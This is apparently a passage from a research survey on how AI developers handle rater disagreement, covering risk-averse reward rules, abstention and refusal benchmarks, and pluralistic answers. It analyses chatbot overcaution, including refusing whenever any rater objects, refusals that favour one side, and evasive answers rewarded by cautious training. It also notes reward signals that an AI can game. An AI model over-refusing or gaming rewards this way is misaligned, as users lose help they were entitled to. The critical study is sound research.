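| All | Baseline | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| All | Highest entropic value | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| All | Smallest spread among near-best | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
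| Most contested fifth | Baseline | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| Most contested fifth | Highest entropic value | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
| Most contested fifth | Smallest spread among near-best | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

DARC reduced the spread and raised the mean. The higher mean is surprising, because a rule that gives up some average satisfaction to avoid low scores can't achieve a higher average than a rule that maximises it if both use the true ratings. The likely explanation is that the answers were chosen using the reward model's scores, not human ratings. Zou and colleagues describe a procedure in which one set of raters selects the answers and another evaluates them, but their appendix reports identical figures for a version of DARC that uses rewrites. If the reward model's scores were used, checking whether a high score stays high when the answer is reworded probably helped to avoid answers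 that the model had overrated. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that caution about human disagreement raises satisfaction.

Other results look more like the expected trade-off. On a model already trained with a form of DPO that allows for mislabelled pairs, DARC reduced the spread of human ratings from 0.69 to 0.58, while the mean rating fell from 8.17 to 8.15. In the automated test on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot prompts, it lowered the average reward of Llama 3.1 8B's answers from 4.53 to 4.46 and their sensitivity to rewording from 6.50 to 5.29. The drop in sensitivity is weak evidence of success because DARC selects for low sensitivity.

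The last column of the table covers the prompts with the worst averages across raters, so it doesn't show whether the least satisfied people fared better. Zou and colleagues also report that eight rewrites per candidate add only about 2 percent to the response time. Their timing breakdown has an entry for scoring the rewrites but none for writing them, which could take longer than writing the original candidates.

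### Who gains from caution

Caution is most justified when a low rating reflects serious harm. In the Pell Grant example, suppose the 80 percent of customers with high incomes rate an answer that mentions the grant 3 and one that omits it 4, while the low-income students rate the same answers 5 and 1. Both answers have a mean of 3.4. With an α of 1, the entropic value is 3.19 for mentioning the grant and 2.43 for omitting it, so the students get the information and the other customers get an answer they rate only one point lower. A developer who doesn't know which group a user belongs to has good reason to accept that tradeoff.

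The same arithmetic gives a small, strongly opposed group almost a veto. The table below compares answer C with progressively more popular alternatives, again with α = 1.

| Ratings from ten people | Mean | Entropic value |
|---|---|---|
| Seven 4s, three 3s (answer C) | 3.7 | 3.58 |
| Six 5s, four 2s (answer A) | 3.8 | 2.84 |
| Eight 5s, two 2s | 4.4 | 3.43 |
| Nine 5s, one 1 | 4.6 | 3.15 |

C beats them all, including an answer that nine of the ten people gave the top score. With ten raters and an α of 1, an answer's value can exceed its lowest rating by at most ln 10, or about 2.3 points. The formula treats a 1 from a student who would miss out on college money the same as a 1 from someone who dislikes a true statement. If one person in ten rejects the evidence that vaccines don't cause autism, a vague answer with C's ratings would beat the correct one. A rater who understood the rule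 could also block an answer by giving it a 1 instead of an honest 2.

A smaller α would weaken both the veto and the protection for the students. Choosing α means deciding how much the majority should give up to spare a minority a bad answer, a value judgment that can't be determined from the ratings. A developer could vary α by topic, using more caution where a bad answer could injure someone and little or none where the dispute is about an established fact.

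Even where caution is appropriate, a narrow spread of ratings doesn't show why an answer offends few people. Raters gave C 4s and 3s because it set out the case for telling the friend and for staying out of it. An answer saying that every relationship is different and only the user can decide might get the same ratings. Its entropic value would then be identical, so training on that value wouldn't favour the more informative answer. The evasive answer may be easier to learn, because the same few sentences fit almost any contested question.

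An answer can also reduce disagreement by taking a side politely. In an example from Zou and colleagues, a user asks whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, is a violation against the American people. The baseline answer argued the critics' case forcefully and scored 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. The answer DARC selected calmly explained the agency's legal basis, said it was lawful according to mainstream legal opinion, and scored 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. The write-up of this case contains a stray citation marker from a chatbot, so its details may be unreliable. As presented, the second answer is more accurate about the law and better liked, but it only mentions debates about the agency's powers, without explaining the critics' argument that the agency changes the definition of a legal firearm without a vote in Congress.

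In each of these cases, the raters' disagreement affects which answer the user receives, but the answer doesn't mention it. Someone who asks about the friend and gets C learns that there are arguments on both sides, but not that six of the ten raters gave the highest possible score to the advice to tell her.

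## Abstention: leaving a contested question undecided

A developer who doesn't want to choose between "tell her" and "stay out of it" can leave the friend question undecided. Researchers use the word "abstention" for three different ways of doing this. The developer can drop the contested pair from the training data. An LLM judge can return no verdict when it compares the two answers. Or the finished chatbot can respond to the user without taking a side. The user sees only the chatbot's response, but the other two kinds of abstention can change it.

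### Chow's rule and the 6 to 4 split

Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd-Calibrator*, trace the idea of letting a model abstain to work that Chow published in 1957. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs c, a number between 0 and 1. A system that gives its most probable answer has an expected cost equal to the chance that this answer is wrong. Chow's rule is therefore to abstain when

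1 − probability of the most likely answer > c

A machine that reads handwritten cheques might give one digit a 60 percent chance of being a 7 and a 40 percent chance of being a 1. If sending the cheque to a clerk costs 30 percent as much as misreading it, the machine should abstain, because the 40 percent chance of error is higher than 30 percent. If the digit had a 90 percent chance of being a 7, the machine should accept that reading.

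Coverage and selective risk describe how such a system performs. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies abstention to identifying molecules, defines coverage as the share of cases the system decides and selective risk as the expected loss on those cases. If the machine decides 700 of 1,000 digits and misreads 35 of them, its coverage is 70 percent and its selective risk is 5 percent. A stricter threshold usually lowers both.

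The formula also accepts the rater split as input. If six of ten raters favour telling the friend, the remaining share is 0.4, so a chatbot with the same threshold for abstaining should stay neutral. But this 40 percent measures disagreement among raters, not the chance that the advice to tell her is an error. Whoever wrote the cheque intended one digit, and the bank can ask which, but no later fact will prove the four raters who voted for staying out of it wrong. Even if the friend turns out to be grateful, they can still believe that outsiders shouldn't interfere.

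Chow's rule can still apply if the 40 percent is the chance that the next person would reject the advice. Khurana and colleagues similarly treat each label in their test data as one sample from the crowd's opinions. Selective risk then depends on whose vote the developer checks against. A chatbot that always advises telling the friend has a risk of 40 percent against a randomly chosen rater and zero against the majority of the whole pool. The penalty for abstaining also becomes harder to set, because a chatbot's silence may suit the four raters much better than the six, whereas a clerk's time costs the bank the same whichever digit is correct.

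Khurana and colleagues tried to adapt abstention to tasks without a single right answer, such as deciding whether a post is hate speech. In their system, a classifier trained on majority labels predicts a probability for each label, and a second component estimates how a crowd would split. The system abstains if the two predictions are far apart. Distance alone would miss some contested posts. If both predictions are 60 to 40, for example, the distance is zero and the system labels the post. Some versions therefore add a penalty for an evenly divided prediction.

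The method roughly matched existing ones on hate speech. It did better at judging whether one sentence follows from another, where it had 100 votes per item to learn from. The researchers measured success partly by accuracy against a single label, so the result is weaker evidence that the system abstained on the right items.

### Dropping contested pairs from the training data

The original release of *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer can remove disagreement from its data. Three people first rated each answer, and two more rated it if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points. The team kept only the three ratings that agreed most. It then dropped the roughly 10 percent of samples in which the scores for either answer to a prompt still differed by more than 2 points. Quality checks also removed ratings from people who consistently disagreed with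 the others. In total, the filtering excluded about half of all the ratings collected.

Keeping the closest three ratings can turn a split into a consensus, so it is not really abstention. Suppose an answer advises telling the friend, and five raters score it 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2. The closest three are the 5s, so the dataset records a unanimous 5 and the answer passes the final check. On a five-point scale, any five scores include three within 2 points of each other. The 10 percent figure therefore understates how much disagreement the process could remove.

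Weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first round to 0.706 after the improvements and 0.791 after the final filter. Clearer instructions probably explain some of this, since the team worked with its rater supplier on how the guidelines applied to unusual cases. But discarding dissenting ratings raises any measure of agreement, whether or not those ratings were mistakes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can differ because of personal preference, and describe the 2-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise.

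A large reward model trained on about 10,000 of these pairs scored 92.0 percent on RewardBench, the highest score there in June 2024. Every RewardBench item has one answer marked as correct, so the result is good evidence that filtered data can teach a model to pick the better answer. It has little bearing on items where no answer is clearly better.

An ordinary reward model has no output that means "undecided", so even after those items are dropped, it scores both answers to the friend question, whether or not it has trained on anything similar. The scores depend on what the answers have in common with other training pairs. If the remaining data include many uncontested questions on which raters preferred candour, such as whether to warn a friend that her landlord is overcharging her, the reward model will probably favour telling her about her partner's infidelity too.

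The two large public reward models that failed Zhang and colleagues' test for recognising contested pairs were both trained on HelpSteer2 data, which excludes contested examples. Models trained on every individual vote also failed, so exclusion can't be the whole explanation, but the result suggests that excluding contested data doesn't solve the problem. Some training rules give contested pairs a low weight instead, which leaves a milder form of the same gap in training.

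Excluding contested pairs can also hide from the developer how a model handles them. HelpSteer2's validation set is 5 percent of the same filtered data, so it contains none of the pairs that the filter removed. A developer who drops contested pairs from training could keep them for testing. Dropping them altogether makes most sense when raters disagree because of a garbled prompt or a rating mistake that nobody can correct. If they disagree over values, the developer can replace the two answers with an example of the response the chatbot should give.

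### Judges that withhold a verdict

LLM judges usually have to name a winner, even when they are close to guessing. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets judges abstain and guarantees that their remaining verdicts will match human ones at a target rate the developer chooses, such as 90 percent.

1. The judge estimates its confidence by imitating several raters. It compares the same pair up to five times, and each prompt includes a few past verdicts from a different person. The system averages the resulting probabilities, and the higher average becomes the judge's confidence.
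2. The developer sets a confidence threshold using a calibration set of about 500 pairs that people have already judged. Starting near 100 percent, the developer lowers the threshold and checks how often the judge disagrees with people on the pairs above it. The process stops before the upper confidence limit on that rate passes 10 percent.
3. A cheap model judges each new pair first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the pair goes to a stronger model, and then to a stronger one still. If none of them is confident enough, the system gives no verdict.

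The upper limit in the second step protects against a calibration set on which the judge happens to disagree with people less often than it would on new pairs. If the judge disagrees with people on 12 of 200 pairs, or 6 percent, the limit is about 8.8 percent and the threshold meets the 10 percent target. With 16 disagreements, or 8 percent, the limit is about 11 percent, so the threshold fails even though the observed rate is below the target. The procedure guarantees that for at least 90 percent of possible calibration sets, the chosen threshold will meet the target on new pairs of the same kind.

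Jung and colleagues tested the guarantee on 1,000 random splits of their data. On real chatbot conversations, GPT-4's verdicts matched people's about 78 percent of the time when it judged every pair. With a target of 85 percent, the cascade gave verdicts on 63 percent of pairs and met the target in 91 percent of the tests. Fewer than a fifth of those verdicts came from GPT-4, and the rest came from cheaper models. On a set of text summaries with a target of 90 percent, the share of pairs that received a verdict fell to 56 percent.

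The researchers also checked whether the judges abstained where people disagreed. They collected three to five votes on each chatbot pair and measured the share that went to the more popular answer. This share averaged 0.815 on pairs where the system abstained and 0.902 on pairs it judged. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about half a standard deviation. If a pool of raters split 60 to 40, the share would average 0.76 with three votes and 0.70 with five. Many of the abstentions must therefore have been on pairs that divided people less than the friend question does.

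A judge can also meet the target while ignoring a large minority, because wherever several people voted, the majority's verdict counts as correct. As raters are added, that verdict matches the majority view in the wider pool more often. If the pool splits 60 to 40 on every question about infidelity and 100 people vote on each pair, a judge that always chooses telling would disagree with only about 2 percent of the labels, well within a 10 percent limit. Adding raters would therefore measure opinion more accurately but reduce the need to abstain, even though opinion was just as divided.

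Later methods mostly improve coverage or extend the guarantee. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) runs the judge twice with the answers in opposite orders and averages the two probabilities, because judges often favour an answer for its position. The closer the average is to 50 percent, the more uncertain the judge is taken to be. To set a threshold for a 10 percent error limit, the method adds 0.9 for every wrong verdict in the calibration set, subtracts 0.1 for every correct one, and requires a total of −1 or less.

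With 100 accepted verdicts, that rule allows nine errors, while the rule in *Trust or Escalate* would allow only five. The looser rule is one reason the newer method can decide more pairs. But its guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so it doesn't limit how often a set will produce a threshold that misses the target. Badshah and colleagues report error rates just below 10 percent and up to 2.4 times as many accepted verdicts as simpler methods under the same limit. They removed ties from the main tests and assumed one correct label for each pair.

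*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) handles 5, 10 or 20 candidate answers instead of two. When a judge spreads its probability over so many options, its confidence becomes a poor guide to agreement. The system makes a shortlist that contains the human favourite with a chosen probability, then either picks from the shortlist or abstains. If each stage has a 10 percent risk of error, the final guarantee is 81 percent agreement (0.9 × 0.9). The guarantee assumes that every set of answers has a single human favourite, which the friend question lacks unless the majority's choice counts as one.

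Abstaining can also be temporary. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain*, use a fast reward model during reinforcement learning and send only the uncertain pairs to a slower LLM judge that reasons before deciding. This picked better answers than sending the same number of pairs at random. The method makes sense for a hard question about a drug dose, where a stronger model may have more relevant knowledge. On the friend question, a stronger model may better predict which answer most people prefer, but it has no extra knowledge that would settle the dispute.

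### Refusals, neutral statements and clarifying questions

When a chatbot takes no side, the user may get one of three different responses. A refusal withholds help, as in "I can't advise you on personal relationships." A neutral statement addresses the topic without recommending anything, such as saying that people disagree about whether to get involved when someone is cheating on their partner. A clarifying question asks for information that might change the answer, such as whether the user saw the cheating or heard about it from someone else.

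A clarifying question is the only form of abstention that can resolve a split, and only if the split came from ambiguity. If the user has heard only a rumour, perhaps nine of the ten raters would advise waiting, but if the user saw the partner with someone else, the raters might still divide 6 to 4 over whether outsiders should interfere.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that don't have a definite answer. The six kinds of question include subjective ones, where the answer depends on personal viewpoint or experience, and two kinds of underspecified ones. In one, a fact is missing, for example when a user says that a vet prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, without mentioning its weight. In the other, it is unclear what the user wants. The main measure is recall,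 the share of these questions on which the model abstains.

No model did well on every type of question. Even Qwen 2.5 32B, the best model on average, had difficulty with questions that had missing information or no universally accepted answer. On one set of medical questions, recall fell almost to zero. Larger models in the Llama family did hardly any better than smaller ones.

Training that rewards correct answers seems to make the problem worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Abstention was 24 percent lower on average in the reasoning models. When one of them was allowed to reason at greater length, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often produced reasoning that expressed doubt, then gave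 a definite final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward is the cause, because a grader that checks for the right result gives no credit for saying that the question has none.

Gaps in training data may also matter. The researchers followed an open model through its training and found that learning from example answers made it worse at noticing missing facts, possibly because the examples included few questions with facts missing. This fits the argument about dropped pairs, since a model doesn't learn to handle situations its training leaves out. A prompt describing when to abstain improved results, which suggests that the models had some ability they weren't using.

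More recent models still struggle on a related test. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks that involve using software tools. In each pair, one version is fine to complete and the other contains a single problem, such as a missing detail or a contradiction. A model passes a pair only if it completes the first version and either refuses or asks for clarification on the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4. On tasks with an ambiguous action, the average was about 39 percent.

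Under this scoring, a model that always refuses gets zero on the paired tasks, whereas recall alone would give it a perfect score on unanswerable questions. On average, the models completed 81 percent of the tasks they should have completed and abstained on 59 percent of the tasks they shouldn't have. Newer models weren't consistently better at abstaining. Later Claude and Gemini models improved, but the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got worse at abstaining as they got better at completing tasks.

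Neither benchmark shows how models handle a conflict of values in particular. The agent tasks contain flaws that a careful person could point out, whereas the friend question has no flaw. *AbstentionBench* includes moral dilemmas, but it defines abstention so broadly that "I don't know", a warning about uncertainty and a detailed answer to part of the question all count. A curt refusal and a careful account of both sides could therefore earn the same credit. The benchmark also treats abstention as the right response to a subjective question, which the six raters who want the user to speak up might dispute.

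People can't always agree on whether a response counts as abstention. For *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark of questions that a model sometimes can't answer, human annotators sorted 70 responses into abstentions, rejections of a false premise and attempted answers. Many of their disagreements involved responses that first declined to answer and then explained what was wrong with the question. Even with abstentions and false-premise rejections merged into one category, kappa between the annotators was only 0.67. This figure is rough because the sample was small, but small differences in abstention rates between models could easily reflect how someone classified borderline responses.

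### When silence favours one side

Abstention is not necessarily neutral, because it can favour one group of raters even though the chatbot endorses neither. This is clearest when raters disagree about whether the chatbot should comply with a request at all. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One answer discusses the game and the other refuses. Suppose six raters prefer the discussion and four prefer the refusal. If the chatbot withholds an answer because of this split, it produces the outcome the four preferred.

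Disputes over whether to comply or refuse were rare among the contested pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined by hand. But when the team used a reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in a benchmark of real user requests, 21 involved such a dispute.

The friend question is a less direct case. A refusal leaves the user free to speak up, but staying silent takes no effort, so someone who was unsure and got no help may well say nothing, which is the outcome the four raters recommended. A neutral statement could have the same effect if it gives the user no reason to act. A refusal is closer to neutral when neither option amounts to doing nothing. If a user asks whether to buy a gold or a silver necklace, a refusal favours neither metal, although it doesn't help the user choose.

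A better argument for abstention is based on the number of people a chatbot advises. Telling every user in this situation to speak up could push a very large number of people towards the same choice, whereas taking no side would preserve the variety of opinion among them, with some telling their friends and others not. The argument is strongest when users already have views and can act on them without help. It gives little reason to abstain with the person designing the game, who wanted ideas rather than permission.

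### Refusing whenever any rater objects

Some developers may want a fixed policy for contested requests. Zhang and colleagues mention the option of refusing if anyone thinks complying is unsafe. This resembles a very cautious training rule that gives the least satisfied rater a veto, except that here a single objection is enough whatever the others think.

The number of raters then affects the outcome as much as their opinions do. The table shows how often at least one person would object if the developer chose raters at random from a large pool.

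| Share of the pool that objects | 4 raters | 10 raters | 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 19% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 59% | 89% | nearly 100% |

Suppose a chatbot refuses a request whenever any rater objects to it. If one person in twenty objects to a request, a developer with four raters would usually comply and one with 100 would almost always refuse. Collecting more votes normally gives a more accurate picture of opinion, but under this rule it mainly makes the chatbot stricter. Careless votes also make it stricter. If raters wrongly mark a safe request as unsafe 2 percent of the time, a panel of ten would block about 18 percent of safe requests.

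A single objection can still be a good reason to stop when the possible harm is severe and the objector may know something the others don't. If one pharmacist in ten warns that a dose is lethal, the developer should withhold the answer until someone checks, and the chatbot's response should then depend on the facts. For objections that rest on values, having the chatbot refuse when more than a fixed share of raters object, such as 30 percent, would at least make the result depend on opinion rather than on the size of the panel. The developer would still have to choose the share, and could reasonably set it lower for requests that might lead to injury than for requests about a video game.

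### What unhelpful answers cost

Users lose out directly when a model abstains. Suppose six raters give the advice to tell the friend a 5 and four give it a 2, while all ten would give a refusal a 2. Refusing lowers the mean rating from 3.8 to 2 and leaves the six less satisfied without benefiting the other four. Under Chow's rule, the model would abstain here only if the developer set the penalty for an unhelpful answer too low.

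Abstaining on every contested item would also mean abstaining far too often, since many rater disagreements are only about length or format. If raters disagreed only about how long an answer about necklaces should be, refusing to answer would not help the user.

Abstaining only on strong conflicts requires a way to detect them. Even Zhang and colleagues' best classifier, if set to catch half of them, would raise about three false alarms for every conflict it found. If the chatbot refused to answer every question the classifier flagged, most refusals would be for questions that didn't strongly divide the raters. Asking a clarifying question does less harm after a false alarm, because it delays the answer by one message instead of withholding it, but automated judges tend to give such questions lower scores.

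## Answers that set out several defensible views

A chatbot can respond to the friend question with answer C, which sets out the case for each choice instead of taking a side or abstaining. Answer C is an attempt at Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that people consider acceptable at a given time.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues start by sorting the possible answers to a question. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The Overton window for a question x is the set of its reasonable answers:

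W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

A model M is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x), meaning that it gives every answer in the window and no others. It can combine these answers in a single response. If the window for the friend question contains only A and B, C meets the definition.

Steerable pluralism means the model takes a perspective as a second input and answers faithfully from it. If the user asks for advice from the standpoint of someone who puts honesty first, a steerable model gives answer A. Distributional pluralism means the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. To match the ten raters, the chatbot would pick at random, giving A six times in ten and B four times in ten, so each user would still see only one side. Distributional pluralism is more useful for simulating an opinion survey than for giving advice.

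A model can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. Suppose 60 percent of a population would tell the friend, 30 percent would stay out of it, and 10 percent would first give the partner a chance to confess. A model that gives these answers 60, 40 and 0 percent of the time comes close to matching the population. Its total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to make the two distributions equal, is only 10 percent, but it never gives users the third view. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, uses a similar example. It also warns that a model can react strongly to a requested perspective by exaggerating a stereotype, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the model was steered faithfully.

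### Coverage and validity

Wu and Bodhwani propose two measures for an answer that sets out several views:

coverage = supported views in the answer / all supported views

validity = supported views in the answer / all views in the answer

A view is "supported" if people hold it or consider it defensible. Suppose a survey finds four such views on the friend question: tell her, stay out of it, let the partner confess first, and wait for firmer evidence. Answer C contains two of them, and the table compares it with three longer answers.

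| Answer | Views | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| C, plus posting the evidence online to shame the partner | 3 | 50% | 67% |
| C, plus letting the partner confess first | 3 | 75% | 100% |
| All four supported views, plus eight that nobody defends | 12 | 100% | 33% |

The second and third answers are equally diverse by a simple count of views, although the second only adds a fringe suggestion. The last answer would score best on coverage alone, but the user has to find four sensible options among its twelve.

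Both measures depend on deciding when two statements express the same view. "Tell her in person" and "tell her over the phone" should count as one view, but automated judges may count them as two. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from collections of arguments, reports that leading language models overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints in a text. A simpler method avoids counting. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) includes a prompt that asks a language model to label each answer to a yes-or-no question as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". C would get the label "both", even though it omits two of the four supported views.

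### OvertonBench

Someone also has to find out which views people hold. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this by surveying 1,208 people chosen to represent the United States. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 15 political questions and 45 about values and everyday life, including "What do you think about cheating in relationships?" The benchmark works in four steps.

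1. Participants write short statements of their own views and vote on other people's statements, choosing agree, disagree or neutral.
2. An algorithm groups participants who voted alike. Each group counts as one viewpoint. The political questions produced an average of 9.6 groups and the others 7.1.
3. Participants read answers from eight language models and rate from 1 to 5 how well each answer represents their own perspective.
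4. An answer covers a group if the group's average rating is at least 4. A model's score is the share of groups it covers, averaged over the questions.

The groups seem to reflect real differences, since people approved of 85 percent of statements written by others in their group and 49 percent of those written by people outside it.

After adjustment for differences between questions, the eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. DeepSeek V3 scored highest, but most of the differences between models were too small to be reliable. When the researchers counted a group as covered if any model covered it, the score rose only to 0.69, so even together the models left out many groups.

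Part of the shortfall comes from very small groups. Poole-Dayan and colleagues collected 28,992 ratings, which works out at about 60 people per question. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight groups, but those four contained only 7 percent of the participants, or about four people. On a question about gay conversion therapy, the same model covered two of 13 groups and scored 0.15, although those two contained 82 percent of the participants. A developer could reasonably leave out an opinion that one person in 60 holds, especially as Sorensen and colleagues' definition requires evidence or significant support, but the benchmark counts the omission as a failure.

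A second version of the score weights each group by its size, which raises the models' results to between 0.43 and 0.53. The models' answers therefore leave out some large groups as well as small ones. On gun control, seven of the eight models covered no groups. The eighth, OpenAI's o4-mini, covered two groups, which together contained 66 percent of the participants.

The ratings also measure whether people feel represented, which they may not even when the answer contains their view. Someone convinced that the friend deserves the truth might give C a 3 because half of it argues the opposite. If people on the other side did the same, C would score zero despite including both views. Measures based only on whether a view is mentioned give much higher results. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) checked whether models' answers about clinical decisions mentioned the relevant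 values, weighted by physicians' own choices, and found average coverage of 0.85. The subject matter also differs, so the two figures don't show how much of the gap comes from the method.

### Coverage and political neutrality

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of models' answers. Across the seven models in both studies, those with better coverage tended to seem less neutral (correlation −0.41). The researchers suggest this is because a model can appear neutral by giving one generic, centrist answer that leaves out minority views, while an answer that presents several positions gives readers more to object to.

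The explanation is plausible, but seven models are far too few to establish the pattern. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.89 to 0.50. The result also depends on o4-mini, which had both the highest coverage and the strongest perceived slant. Among the other six models, the correlation is about 0.08. The comparison does support the narrower point that neutrality and coverage are different properties, so a developer can't substitute one for the other.

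Repeating such a study for every new model would be expensive, so the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each participant's ratings. They report a rank correlation of 0.88 between human and predicted results, but in that test they replaced the human ratings for only one model at a time. Across all eight models, the predicted and human scores for the political questions have a rank correlation of only about 0.26, largely because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in the predicted scores and seventh in the human ones. The automated version is therefore a weak guide to which of several similar models covers the most views.

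### Training a model for coverage

The simplest way to get an answer like C is to prompt a model to include several perspectives. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, instead train the model to do this without a special prompt. Their method, OP-GRPO, uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) with a reward for covering many views.

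Training starts with social situations, each paired with at least five perspectives that serve as a reference list. The model first learns from 16,000 example answers written by a larger model. Each example lists named perspectives and then combines them in a readable summary. In the reinforcement learning stage, every answer earns a reward with three parts:

reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

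To calculate coverage, a small language model compares the meaning of each perspective in the answer with each one on the reference list. Two perspectives match if each is the other's closest counterpart and they are similar enough. Each perspective on the list can be matched only once, so paraphrases don't raise coverage. Uniqueness is the share of perspectives in the answer that are distinct. Suppose the answer lists "tell her", "be honest with her" and "stay out of it", and the reference list has the four views from the earlier table. Coverage is then 50 percent (two of four), and uniqueness is 67 percent (two of three).

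The table compares trained models with models only prompted to give several views. The first score is an automated test's average estimate of the probability that an answer implies the reference perspectives. The second comes from an adapted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Model | Reference perspectives | OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
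| Qwen2.5 3B, OP-GRPO | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3 8B, OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training improved both models on both tests, but the gain was much larger on perspectives from the same collection as the training data. The small models beat GPT-5.4 on that test but trailed it on OvertonBench. Part of what the small models learned is probably the style of the reference list. Fu and colleagues call these references human perspectives, but a version of ChatGPT wrote the originals and people reviewed them. The researchers acknowledge that the collection may lean towards majority values.

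The uniqueness reward mainly affected answer length. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter model's answers kept growing after the first 20 training steps, because repeating a view in different words gave the model more chances to match a reference. With the reward, length levelled off and coverage stayed about the same. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage lowered the first score in the table from 54.6 to 43.7 on situations with five reference perspectives.

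The reward has no term for validity. Adding the advice to shame the partner online would leave coverage at 50 percent and uniqueness at 100 percent, so the fringe view would not lower the reward. An additional view might match a reference by chance, so the reward encourages the model to include doubtful ones. Fu and colleagues could subtract points for every unmatched perspective, but that would also penalize sensible views missing from the reference list. A penalty would work best with a list that many people had checked for omissions.

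Users often reveal their view when they ask a question, and this can undo some of the training. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the claims people made in real discussions. Models covered fewer of those claims when the prompt disclosed the user's belief. Someone who writes "I should stay out of it, right?" may therefore get a narrower answer than someone who asks neutrally, although the first user probably has more need to hear the other side.

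### Raters who accept more than one answer

Raters who must pick one answer will do so even if they find both acceptable, so a 6 to 4 vote doesn't show whether the six who chose A would also have accepted B. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let raters accept any number of answers in *Hidden Consensus*, a study of 20 people in Malaysia. The researchers collected topics from Malaysian forums and videos and used a language model to turn them into prompts about subjects such as religion, labour and the use of Malay at work. For each prompt, three participants judged three answers.

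For 85 of 107 prompts (79 percent), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. A dataset that kept only the top answer to each prompt would have discarded the others. The participants' written explanations show why some of these answers appealed to them. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted an answer that gave pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

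The 79 percent mostly reflects how often participants accepted answers, and doesn't show that different groups of people supported different answers. Participants accepted 625 of 963 answers, or 65 percent. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more answers would have reached a majority on about 80 percent of prompts. On a stricter test, 21.5 percent of prompts had at least two answers that all three participants accepted, compared with about 18 percent by chance.

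Chua and colleagues also report that picking a single winner for each prompt made the first answer look dominant, with 57 wins against 36 and 14 for the others, although the second answer was accepted more often overall. But 41 percent of prompts had no unique winner, so the tie-breaking rule could explain much of the first answer's lead.

Even so, asking about acceptability is useful because it separates two kinds of split. If nine of the ten raters on the friend question would accept either A or B, the pair is hardly contested and the chatbot could give either answer. If the six who preferred A find B unacceptable and the four who preferred B find A unacceptable, the case for C is much stronger. A developer would need more than three raters per prompt to tell these situations apart, and would still have to test C, because people who accept two separate answers may not want to read a combination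 of them.

### Developers' rules on contested topics

OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules that resemble Overton pluralism, with exceptions for settled facts. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI asked the models to describe the significant views on a topic fairly and to give more attention to those with better evidence. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks for balanced information where informed people disagree because of their values or ambiguous evidence. It also asks Claude to state clear facts plainly and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues.

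Anthropic has tested political even-handedness with pairs of prompts that ask for the same help on opposing sides of an issue, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Comparing the quality of the two essays mainly tests steerable pluralism, which here means how well a model argues for whichever side the user requests. A model could do well on this test and still give a one-sided answer to a user who asks what to think.

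### False balance

Setting out several views can mislead when the evidence supports only one. If a fifth of the public believes that vaccines cause autism, an answer that presents this belief alongside the scientific findings makes the question seem open. Sorensen and colleagues' definition doesn't clearly prevent this, because an answer can count as reasonable either if the evidence is suggestive or if many people agree with it. However, they allow additional restrictions and recognise false balance as a risk.

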